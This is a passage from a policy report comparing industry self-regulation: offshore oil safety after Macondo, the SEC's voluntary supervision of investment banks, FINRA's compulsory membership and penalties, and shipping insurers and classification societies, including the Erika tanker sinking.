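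API also opposed stricter accident reporting, calling the requirements that MMS introduced in 2006 burdensome. Reports of injuries, fires and crane accidents then rose sharply, which suggests that companies had been leaving many out. MMS also wanted companies to report gas releases, because a leak that doesn't ignite can warn of a later one that does. After the industry objected, it required reports only of leaks that triggered a shutdown. In 2016 MMS's successor still couldn't compare American gas leaks with those in other countries.

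### What the spill commission found

The presidential commission on the spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that lobbying had compromised API as a standard-setter. Industry officials told the commission that API's proposed safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already reach. Writing standards by consensus predictably leads to this, because a company that would find a stricter standard expensive can hold out against it. When the government copies such a standard into law, the least ambitious companies in effect set the legal minimum for everyone.

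The commission found no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well, testing the cement, or running negative-pressure tests, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. These gaps mattered at Macondo. Halliburton, the cement contractor, used a mixture that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The crew carried on after several negative-pressure tests didn't show that the well was sealed. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) reports that no one in authority onshore, at BP or in government, had to review the results before work continued.

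API's director for exploration and production accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, on API's website). This would be a good objection if only BP had been at fault, but two contractors that also worked for BP's competitors contributed to the disaster. Transocean, which ran the rig, was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and Halliburton had worked on most of the world's deepwater wells. BP did have a bad history, including a 2005 refinery explosion that killed 15 people, but companies in the Gulf had also reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009.

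The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both places, so the commission blamed differences in culture and regulation rather than the nature of the work.

The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show how much safer European rules would have made the Gulf. The commission drew on figures from a drilling contractors' association, an oil producers' association and a group of national regulators. The regulators' figures began only in 2007 and, for Europe, covered only Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. Some of the other figures were for North America as a whole. The Gulf had thousands of shallow-water platforms and many small companies, so the type of work and the type of employer may explain part of the gap.

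Death rates are also a poor guide to the danger of a blowout. They mostly reflect accidents such as falls and crane failures, which kill one or two people at a time. The Macondo blowout happened even though BP said its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, and its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent.

A comparison within the Gulf gives some further support for stronger regulation. When companies began to build production facilities in deep water, there were no rules or standards for them, so from 1995 MMS reviewed the risks of each project as a whole, much as in a safety case. By the time of the 2016 study, these facilities had produced more than 6 billion barrels of oil with one death and no significant pollution. MMS still regulated deepwater drilling the older way, and 31 people had died drilling 4,315 deepwater wells by 2013. Drilling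 is more dangerous than production, so the reviews can't account for the whole difference.

### The case for an oil-industry INPO

The commission wanted both stronger government regulation and an industry safety institute modelled on INPO. Oil companies had a similar motive to the nuclear utilities, because the spill had hurt them all, and they could easily afford an institute. Government inspectors were unlikely ever to know as much about drilling as the industry's experts. The government also had even more power over oil companies than over nuclear utilities, because it managed the publicly owned seabed and could make participation in the institute a condition of drilling there.

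The differences between the industries were also substantial:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Drilling rigs move between wells and meet different rock each time, and there are far more offshore installations than nuclear plants.
- Oil companies range from global giants to small independents, and they compete with one another. Executives feared that cooperation on safety could expose them to antitrust claims.
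- They also have more technical secrets. Michael Bromwich, then the head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might not let competitors' staff inspect their rigs.
- Contractors do most of the work. The National Academies described in 2012 how some oil companies had merged, cut their research and come to rely on outside firms for tasks they once did themselves, such as designing wells.

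The commission thought the institute could cope with the number of sites by starting with the riskiest wells. The number of exploratory rigs was close to the number of nuclear sites. The commission also pointed out that nuclear utilities had been fragmented before Three Mile Island, but they had fewer secrets to protect from one another than oil companies did.

Contractors also make offshore drilling harder to inspect than a nuclear plant. An INPO team can see most of what matters at a plant by examining one utility. At Macondo, such a team would have had to follow decisions between BP, Transocean and Halliburton, whose staff often didn't know what the others had assumed. The commission therefore wanted members to make their contractors follow the institute's safety rules too.

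Its firmest condition was that the institute be independent of API. It also proposed audits staffed like INPO's and suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. The industry's trade press was fairly receptive. An editorial in the Oil & Gas Journal complained that the commission had condemned a whole industry for one disaster, but backed some form of collaborative inspection.

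### What API built instead

In March 2011, two months after the commission reported, API announced the Center for Offshore Safety. ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety* reports that API had studied five other safety programmes, including INPO and Responsible Care. The Center would belong to API's standards and certification arm, which had separate funding, and would rely on outside auditors. API noted that national accreditation bodies regularly audited that arm. *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (McIntyre, 2011) criticised this arrangement.

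Separate funding and accreditation offer some protection against lobbyists interfering in a particular audit, but they do much less to reassure the public that the Center would criticise its members or support a rule that API opposed. INPO was also created by its industry, but it doesn't lobby.

Meanwhile, the government had finally made safety management compulsory. An October 2010 rule gave companies until November 2011 to set up a full system based on API's 1993 standard, and until November 2013 to submit their first audit. A second rule, in 2013, gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required an independent auditor from an accredited firm to lead each audit. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), created in 2011, is now in charge.

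The Center helped carry out these rules. It wrote the audit procedures and accredited three auditing firms, and BSEE incorporated three of its documents into the 2013 rule. The Center therefore had a much closer connection to the law than Responsible Care had, and part of API was once again writing standards for the government to adopt. The Center also collects members' data on accidents and near misses, publishes an annual report on safety performance and holds a yearly forum open to non-members.

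These audits are closer to Responsible Care's certification than to INPO's peer evaluations. The National Academies committee wasn't convinced that outside auditors were the best choice, and thought a truly independent internal audit could do more to make a company take responsibility for its own safety. It also found that BSEE received too little information from the audits to tell whether the systems worked. Seven years later, companies still had to send BSEE plans for correcting problems found in audits, but the plans didn't have to address root causes.

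### The companies that stayed outside

The Center at first admitted only companies that operated in deep water. When it opened membership to others, the smaller companies working in shallower water chose not to join because of the cost. In 2016 its members were 13 oil and gas operators, mostly major international companies, and some drilling contractors and service firms. Since 79 companies had sent safety figures to the government for 2013, the Center probably represented only about one in six operators.

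Most of the 79 losses of well control on the commission's list happened to companies smaller than large oil companies such as BP, Shell and Chevron, so a safety body made up only of large companies would miss much of the risk. The list doesn't show that smaller companies were more careless, because they also drilled many of the Gulf's shallow wells.

The National Academies recommended in 2016 that the Center leave API and that membership become part of the test of whether a company is fit to work offshore. If the Center stayed inside API, requiring membership would force small oil companies to support an organisation whose lobbying they might oppose, and would give their larger competitors some control over who could drill.

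The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied that the Center had already started much of what the committee recommended. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), he said he would love every company to join, but that non-members could already use the Center's free documents. Referring to the compulsory safety and environmental management systems (SEMS), he said, "Essentially, every SEMS audit has used our tools and methodology."

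This reasonably answers the complaint that the Center helps only its members. Sharing a good audit method with everyone is better for safety than keeping it for 13 companies. But free access also removes a reason to join, and a company that downloads the documents doesn't have to share its own near misses or explain a bad result to its peers. Williams's reply also didn't settle whether the Center is independent. *Advancing Safety and Sustainability Offshore Through COS*, which the American Petroleum Institute wrote as the Center entered its second decade, still described the Center as the institute's own.

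### Neither insurers nor leases closed the gap

By 2023, companies responsible for two-thirds of offshore production were active in the Center, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). Companies that weren't active produced the other third, so active membership cannot have been a general requirement of federal leases or insurers. An individual insurer may have asked for it, but offshore oil has had no equivalent of NEIL, the nuclear insurer that expects its customers to belong to INPO.

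The government could have used its leases to require membership. The 2016 committee listed several ways to require or encourage it, such as making it a condition of new leases, changing the qualifications for holding a lease, or inspecting non-members more often. The committee left open whether the regulator or the industry should impose the requirement.

Insurers had less leverage. After the spill, premiums reportedly rose by 15 to 25 percent in shallow water and by up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs. If careful and careless companies working at the same depth paid the same increase, it gave neither a new reason to improve. The largest companies could also pay for a major accident themselves, and they were the most likely to belong to the Center. Smaller companies depended more on insurance, but most hadn't joined. An insurer using the Center's findings would therefore have had less information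 about the smaller companies, even though it could influence them more.

The law also limited what insurers could lose. Companies had to pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but a 1990 statute capped their liability for many other damages at $75 million. The cap didn't apply if a company had been grossly negligent or had broken a relevant federal regulation. The lack of a rule on cement could therefore save a company the cost of a test and make the cap harder to remove after an accident.

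Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, or abolishing it. Small companies objected that they couldn't afford the insurance, and the effort stalled. Proposals for mutual insurance funds had not become law by the end of 2010 either. Such a fund would have given each company a direct financial interest in its competitors' safety, as the retrospective premium does for nuclear utilities.

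### Signs of improvement

In its 2023 study, the National Academies committee judged that safety management had improved considerably since Macondo. It rated most of the industry as approaching the middle of a five-level scale on most of the 15 elements it examined. It credited the compulsory safety systems, stricter rules on well control, better training and data sharing, and inspections that focused on the greatest risks. But it said the industry still lacked a visible, collective commitment to a safety culture.

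These are expert judgments rather than measurements. The committee couldn't find enough data to calculate how the risk of a catastrophe had changed, and the figures on fires and leaks varied too much from year to year to show a trend. Williams, who had run the Center until May 2020 and was now its consultant, was a member of the committee. The National Academies disclosed this as a conflict of interest but said they needed someone with his kind of experience. Even if the judgments are right, the Center's share of the credit is unclear, because its work began at almost the same time as the compulsory rules.

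The evidence on candour is slightly better. BSEE pays for a separate reporting scheme, SafeOCS, in which a neutral organisation collects reports of accidents and near misses. Companies with more than 90 percent of production take part in its voluntary reporting, compared with two-thirds for the Center. Some companies may prefer a neutral collector to an API body, but they could just as well be avoiding the Center's fees and audits. SafeOCS took more than a decade to begin publishing consistent industry-wide figures, and companies worry that their disclosures could expose them to legal liability.

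Rig workers also have reasons not to report hazards. A few weeks before the explosion, researchers working for Transocean surveyed crews on the Deepwater Horizon and three other rigs. About 46 percent of those surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. The right to stop work, introduced later, should help, but contract workers may doubt that it will protect them if the oil company can hire another firm.

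Contractors do at least 80 percent of the work offshore, but BSEE can't directly order them to follow its safety-management rules and has to act through the companies that hold the leases. An industry body could avoid this limit by admitting contractors as full members and inspecting them itself, and the Center already has some contractor members. But a contractor can stay out and keep working unless its customers insist that it join.

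## Wall Street: a voluntary programme for investment banks and compulsory membership of FINRA

Oil contractors can choose to stay outside their industry's body, but US federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine, suspend and expel its members. Finance offers the clearest test of compulsory membership, although bad stockbroking doesn't kill people the way a blowout does. Some AI developers cite FINRA as a model for their own industry.

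The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, oversees FINRA. Between 2004 and 2008 it also ran a voluntary programme for the largest investment banks, called Consolidated Supervised Entities. The programme shows how a supervisor fares when the firms it watches are free to leave, although it wasn't self-regulation, because government officials did the supervising.

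### Supervision the banks could leave

In the early 2000s the SEC regulated the American brokerage arm of each big investment bank. No law gave it authority over the parent company, which also owned foreign and derivatives businesses. The European Union planned to supervise such groups itself unless an authority in their home country did so to a similar standard. The SEC offered to be that authority through a voluntary programme. Joining it let the banks' European operations avoid EU oversight, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

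Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined the programme. Each parent company agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group, report regularly on its risks, and calculate its capital by the international standards that ordinary banks used. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without new unsecured loans.

In return, the banks got an easier capital rule for their brokerages. Under the ordinary rule, a brokerage calculating its capital had to mark down its securities by fixed percentages to allow for losses. Banks in the programme could set this allowance with their own statistical models, which usually made it smaller and let the firm do more business with the same money.

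The SEC could ask questions and argue, but it had no statutory power to make a parent company raise capital or sell risky assets. If a bank resisted, the SEC could tighten the conditions of the easier capital rule or withdraw it. Withdrawing it would have forced the brokerage to find a lot of capital at once, probably when the bank was already in trouble. Withdrawal looks like the kind of penalty Ayres and Braithwaite considered too drastic to be useful.

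### Bear Stearns

By early 2008 Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. Many of those assets depended on mortgages. The bank still met the programme's capital requirement because the international standards treated highly rated mortgage securities as fairly safe.

In the second week of March, lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns and stopped lending to it even against good collateral. The programme's liquidity test had assumed that unsecured loans might disappear but that secured lending would continue. The bank's ready money fell from about $18 billion to about $2 billion in three days, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend with help from the Federal Reserve.

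The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published his audit, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, in September 2008. He concluded that SEC staff had known about Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but had done nothing to limit them (Los Angeles Times, *SEC faults itself in Bear debacle*). He also found that the bank had sometimes failed to comply with the spirit of the programme, according to Scholl's *SEC Dropped The Ball* (CBS News).

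The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. By then it had no banks left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said recent events had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work", and he said the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme.

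Cox had been asking Congress for more power, and his explanation blamed the law rather than his agency. Kotz's audit suggests that the SEC didn't fully use the influence it had. If it never pressed Bear Stearns to hold fewer mortgages, we can't know whether the bank would have refused or left the programme. Officials may still have been reluctant to press because banks were free to leave. But compulsory supervision could fail too. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that had no choice about its federal supervisor, collapsed the day before Cox's announcement.

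### Did the programme cause the collapse?

According to a popular account of the crisis, the SEC abolished a limit of about 12 to 1 on the banks' leverage in 2004, and their leverage then rose to 30 to 1 or more. In a 2008 article for American Banker, Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, blamed the new capital rule for the banks' losses. If he was right, the rule that the SEC offered the banks as an incentive to join the programme later caused their collapse.

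Erik Sirri, who directed the SEC division that ran the programme, rejected this account in a speech the next year. The old limit on debt hadn't applied to the largest brokerages, which had long used a different test, and neither test restricted how much the parent company could borrow. Government Accountability Office figures also showed that some of the five banks had at least as much debt relative to their shareholders' money in 1998 as they did shortly before the crisis.

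Sirri was defending his own division, but the 1998 figures make it hard to treat the 2004 rule as the main cause. More likely, the programme failed to stop a build-up of risk that had other causes. It may also have done some harm as a "smoke screen", in King and Lenox's phrase, because lenders who thought the SEC was watching the whole group had less reason to examine it closely themselves.

### How FINRA membership became compulsory

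FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was voluntary at first. Stockbrokers who traded outside the exchanges set it up in 1939, after a 1938 law let them form associations under the SEC's supervision. The law also let the association bar its members from giving non-members the discounts that brokers gave one another. Non-members had to pay the same prices as ordinary customers, which made it hard for them to compete. The chemical industry's association had no comparable rule.

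Some firms stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly, which meant running a second inspection system for a small part of the industry. In 1983 Congress closed that system and made membership compulsory. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

A new firm now goes through the following steps:

1. It registers with the SEC as a broker or dealer under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.
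2. It applies to FINRA, because the Act forbids registered firms from trading for the public unless they belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary stockbrokers. (A firm that trades only on an exchange to which it belongs can be exempt.)
3. FINRA checks its owners, finances and business plan, and can refuse it or restrict what it does.
4. The staff who deal with customers pass FINRA's examinations and register individually.

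FINRA's closed membership is written into law. A utility that left INPO could at least try to find other oversight and insurance, but a brokerage has no legal substitute for FINRA.

The government checks that power. When FINRA wants a new rule or a higher fee, its board approves the proposal and sends it to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC can change or delete an existing FINRA rule at any time. If FINRA's staff accuse a firm of misconduct, the firm can settle or go before a hearing panel, which may include people from other firms. It can then appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. These checks partly answer the objection that a cartel would also like closed membership, since a firm whose rivals expelled it for charging too little could appeal to officials outside the industry.

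Taxpayers do not fund FINRA. Regulatory fees on members made up about 60 percent of its $1.66 billion operating revenue in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). These fees rise with members' trading and income. The rest of the revenue came from charges for services such as examinations and from work for other regulators. FINRA can spend fines only on specific purposes that its board approves, such as educating investors, which reduces any temptation to fine firms to cover its running costs.

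FINRA relies on legal minimum standards and compulsory membership, with hardly any pressure from insurers. If a brokerage fails and its customers' money or securities are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 per customer. It charges its members a flat percentage of their revenue, so careful and careless firms pay the same rate.

### What FINRA's penalties amount to

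A firm expelled from FINRA can no longer deal in securities for the public. Its customers must move their accounts, and most brokerages would have to close. Unlike members of Responsible Care, a firm can't avoid charges by resigning first, because FINRA can still bring them for two years after it leaves.

The people who ran the firm can often find work at another, so FINRA also suspends individuals or bars them from the business. The table combines FINRA's *Key Statistics* for 2020 to 2024 with its annual report and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The fines for years before 2025 include illegal profits that FINRA ordered firms to give up.

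| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Repayment to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

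FINRA has about 3,200 members and expelled 20 firms in six years, so a member's average chance of expulsion was roughly one in a thousand a year. That is far below the 3 percent needed in the twenty-firm example, but the average includes thousands of firms that have done nothing to deserve expulsion. The chance must be far higher for a firm that steals from its customers, though these figures can't show how high.

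FINRA's power to bar individuals probably deters more misconduct than its power to expel firms. It barred individuals about 1,300 times over the same period. A bar can end a broker's career for his own misconduct without shutting the firm and putting his honest colleagues out of work. None of the industry bodies in nuclear power, chemicals or offshore oil has a comparable legal power over the people who work for its members.

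### Repeat offenders and missed frauds

FINRA's powers haven't got rid of dishonest brokers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied FINRA's public records on brokers and advisers. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and around a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found work in the industry again within a year, often at firms that employed many others with similar records.

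Some firms apparently specialise in hiring people whom better firms have dismissed, so compulsory membership hasn't produced a shared standard of conduct. FINRA's members range from global banks to offices with a handful of salespeople, and a small firm that cheats retired customers may not care what Goldman Sachs thinks of it. The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes individual records. Nobody could do a similar study of nuclear plants, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

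FINRA and its predecessor also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was exposed in December 2008 as a Ponzi scheme, ran a member firm and had served on the association's board. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through another member firm. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated partly because they weren't sure the certificates counted as securities and so fell within their authority.

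The SEC missed both frauds too, after receiving detailed warnings of its own, so industry influence, including Madoff's place on the board, may not fully explain the failures. Both organisations had trouble following a fraud from one kind of business into another. This still matters because FINRA regulates stockbrokers but not independent investment advisers or insurance agents, so a barred broker may be able to reach some of the same customers through another kind of licence.

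Critics disagree about which way the industry's influence pushes FINRA. Its board includes representatives of member firms, and in 2025 it returned $150 million to members, about twice what it imposed in fines that year. The rebate alone isn't evidence of favouritism, because FINRA is a non-profit and its investments had done well. But it was also cutting staff through a voluntary buyout and planned to spend about 10 percent less in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

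InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives of small brokerages think FINRA is too tough on them because they lack the money and influence to fight back. The executives could be right even if FINRA is too gentle overall. But small firms might also commit more of the abuses that are easy to prove.

### Alpine and the power to expel

The most serious legal challenge to FINRA's power to expel members came from Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In 2019 FINRA accused the firm of charging customers unreasonable fees and misusing their assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel found against Alpine, ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million and stop the misconduct, and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and that October it sued FINRA in federal court.

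In April 2023, with the internal appeal still pending, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel Alpine. FINRA said the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Under the rules of the time, the expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

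Alpine argued that this gave government power to a private company. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency, but the agency must keep the final say. An appeal to the SEC might be little help to a brokerage that has already lost its customers and closed. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted this part of the argument and ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine through the fast procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but it let the proceeding continue.

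One judge would have gone further. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* describes his objection that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions as they happen. On that view, later review isn't enough, because years of private prosecution can badly hurt a firm even if it eventually wins. If this view were accepted, the SEC would probably have to direct FINRA's cases from the start, which would make FINRA hard to tell apart from a branch of the SEC.

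FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expulsion before it takes effect. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, and the case went back to a lower court. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private body under adequate SEC control. She also held that she had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim to a jury trial because that claim belongs in an appeals court. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal again, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

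Alpine hasn't yet lost its membership for good. FINRA's appeals council upheld the expulsion in March 2025 but suspended it until the SEC could review it, and Alpine asked for that review in April. In early June 2026 the SEC's docket for the case, *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-22471*, listed scheduling orders and extensions but no decision. Alpine had asked for two of the delays, and a lapse in government funding in October 2025 caused another, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time*.

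More than four years after the hearing panel's decision, the expulsion still hadn't taken effect. Reviewing expulsions before they take effect protects a firm that FINRA has treated unfairly, but it leaves customers exposed for longer if FINRA is right. Slow reviews also hurt firms. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the power of federal agencies, describes a broker named Frank Black who spent ten years in proceedings over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. The SEC took four of those years to decide his first appeal. A deadline for the SEC, with temporary limits on the accused firm in the meantime, would help firms and customers more than either instant expulsion or review with no deadline.

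The courts haven't settled whether FINRA can impose penalties without a jury. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC couldn't use its in-house judges to seek fines for fraud, and FINRA's opponents want that ruling extended to FINRA. In June 2026 another federal appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a brokerage owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about the lack of jury trials (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

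The Alpine ruling matters most for bodies that the law requires firms to join. A purely private club can usually expel a member without asking the government, because the member can carry on its business outside. INPO falls somewhere between the two. It probably faces less constitutional risk than FINRA because no statute requires utilities to join, but leaving it would be nearly as hard as leaving FINRA.

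### Can a body that punishes hear confessions?

FINRA can bring a disciplinary case against a firm over misconduct that the firm itself reported. It may also pass the information to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, to which it referred 1,729 cases in 2025. It therefore compels disclosure rather than relying on goodwill. Its rules require firms to report serious violations that they discover in their own business, and its investigators can demand documents and testimony.

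FINRA's private status makes those demands stronger. A person can refuse to answer a government investigator's questions if the answers might incriminate him, but courts have generally held that this constitutional right doesn't apply against FINRA, so FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to answer. If the courts treated FINRA as part of the government, it could lose this power as well as its freedom to hire its own officers.

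FINRA has tried to encourage firms to be honest about their faults. It gives credit for unusual cooperation, and in 2025 it expanded a Rapid Remediation Program, which lets firms fix some widespread problems informally before they become formal cases. A lawyer quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* saw a broader shift from punishing firms towards getting problems fixed in less serious cases. This is close to waiving the fine for firms that admit a fault and correct it. It might lead firms to disclose more problems, but a decline in formal cases could also mean that FINRA had simply become more lenient.

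These methods get firms to report what the rules require, probably after their lawyers have read the draft. Firms have much less reason to volunteer a mistake that broke no rule and hurt nobody, or to describe one in front of competitors, as utility executives do at INPO's meetings.

FINRA needs less candour from its members than INPO does because brokers leave records. It processes an average of 885 billion market events a day, and it can compare what a firm told its customers with what the firm bought and sold. INPO has no such record of whether a tired operator ignored an alarm. A body that punishes is therefore better suited to dealing with misconduct that shows up in data than with weaknesses that only insiders can describe.

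Even in finance, trading data can miss fraud. Madoff reported trades that never took place, so surveillance of real trades couldn't expose him. Investigators needed to check his claims with the firms that would have held the securities, or hear from someone who knew about the fraud. But a warning from an insider isn't always enough. One of the early warnings about Stanford came from a former employee, who alleged fraud in a claim before the association's own arbitrators in 2003, more than five years before the scheme collapsed.

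## Shipping: insurers and classification societies

Insurers have little influence over stockbrokers but a lot over shipowners, because a ship can hardly trade without insurance. An owner normally needs the approval of two private organisations. A classification society inspects the ship's hull and machinery and, if they meet its technical rules, assigns the ship a class. A protection and indemnity club (P&I club), a mutual insurer owned by shipowners, covers damage the ship does to other people and the environment. The clubs want a class certificate before they insure a ship, and treaties and port states (the countries whose ports the ship visits) require proof of insurance.

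An owner that loses class therefore risks losing its insurance, and then the use of most major ports. This is nearly as severe as expulsion from FINRA, though no single body makes the decision. An owner can also find out after an accident that it has no cover, because it breached its duties. *Navigating a Risk Filled Sea* (2020), an article on American and English marine insurance, explains that such a breach can void the policy.

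Governments also rely on the societies. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, often lets the classification society issue the safety certificates that international conventions require. If the society is too lenient, it can mislead the insurers, the ports and the flag state at once.

### How the clubs share losses

The twelve clubs in the International Group of P&I Clubs together cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, the twelve share the next $90 million, and the Group buys reinsurance for anything above that (West P&I, *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*). For 2026/27, the main reinsurance programme covers claims up to $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion of cover on top (UK P&I Club, *Circular 22.25*).

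The table shows who pays for claims of different sizes. It assumes for simplicity that the clubs split the shared part equally.

| Size of claim | Club that insured the ship | Each of the other eleven clubs | Reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $60 million | $14.2 million | $4.2 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | $17.5 million | $7.5 million | Nothing |
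| $1 billion | $17.5 million | $7.5 million | $900 million |

On a $100 million claim, the other clubs pay $82.5 million for a ship they didn't choose to insure. A club could profit by insuring badly maintained ships, because it would keep the premiums while its partners paid most of any large claim. Each club therefore has good reason to care how strict the others are about the ships they accept, as nuclear utilities do about each other's safety under the retrospective premium.

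The clubs also have reason to worry about claims above $100 million, because they own a reinsurer, Hydra, that covers part of some higher layers, and because a big loss can raise what they all pay for reinsurance the following year. West P&I reported that reinsurance for 2025/26 cost more for every category of vessel, after the Baltimore bridge accident and an active hurricane season.

The reinsurance charge does little to reward an owner for being careful, because the Group sets it by type of ship, according to each type's record of claims. At Steamship Mutual's published 2026/27 rates, the charge is about $57,600 for a tanker of 100,000 gross tons carrying heavy oil and about $314,700 for a passenger ship of the same size. It is the same for a tanker with corroded tanks as for a sound tanker of the same type and size. A club could correct for this by charging the worse owner more for the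 club's own part of the cover, but only if it knew the tanks were corroded.

### The Erika

On 11 December 1999 the tanker Erika was crossing the Bay of Biscay in a storm with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship began to lean to one side, and the crew found cracks in the deck. The next day it broke in two off Brittany. The French navy rescued all 26 crew members, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast.

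The Erika was both classed and insured. Over 24 years it had eight names, three flags and four classification societies, all of them members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). France's commission of enquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), which investigated the loss, traced the ship to a Maltese company owned by two Liberian ones, but couldn't establish with certainty who owned those. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* describes what the last two societies knew about the ship's condition.

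In April 1997 the French society Bureau Veritas found the No. 2 ballast tanks, which held seawater, in an unacceptable state. Corrosion had thinned some of the steel by up to 19 percent, and the worst parts needed replacing. The ship's manager then considered moving the ship to RINA, an Italian society, which surveyed it in February 1998. The surveyors found that parts of the main deck had lost 18 to 68 percent of their thickness. They also found holes in the deck and cracked frames in the ballast tanks. RINA wouldn't accept the ship without major repairs.

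The manager dropped the plan to join RINA that March, and the ship stayed with Bureau Veritas. When the ship's certificate ran out in June, Bureau Veritas extended it by a few days so that the ship could sail empty to a repair yard in Montenegro, where it transferred to RINA.

IACS already had rules to stop owners from changing societies to escape repairs. The new society had to accept the old one's recommendations and report back to it. RINA also had to carry out a special survey, the most demanding kind, which covered every tank and included about 7,000 measurements of the steel's thickness. The CPEM thought this was too few for a ship of that size. The measurements did show that the deck had lost 14 to 16 percent of its thickness on average and as much as 26 percent in places, but RINA gave the Erika its highest class.

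The Erika's next annual survey was due by 15 November 1999. RINA checked the engine in August but didn't inspect the ballast tanks until 22 to 24 November, a week after the deadline. The surveyor saw that beams under the deck had thinned but didn't measure them. RINA told the owner to have them measured before January 2000, and the ship kept its class. A contractor reportedly came aboard in Spain to do the work but put it off because some equipment was missing. The ship sank less than three weeks after the survey.

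The CPEM calculated that the hull could have withstood the storm if all its parts and joints had been intact. It concluded that one element failed first and the damage then spread. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed serious corrosion in the No. 2 ballast tanks, according to ITIC's *Erika*. MarineLink's *Sunken Tanker in State of Corrosion* (2000) quotes the official description of the ship as a "patchwork of metal sheets of different thickness and varied quality".

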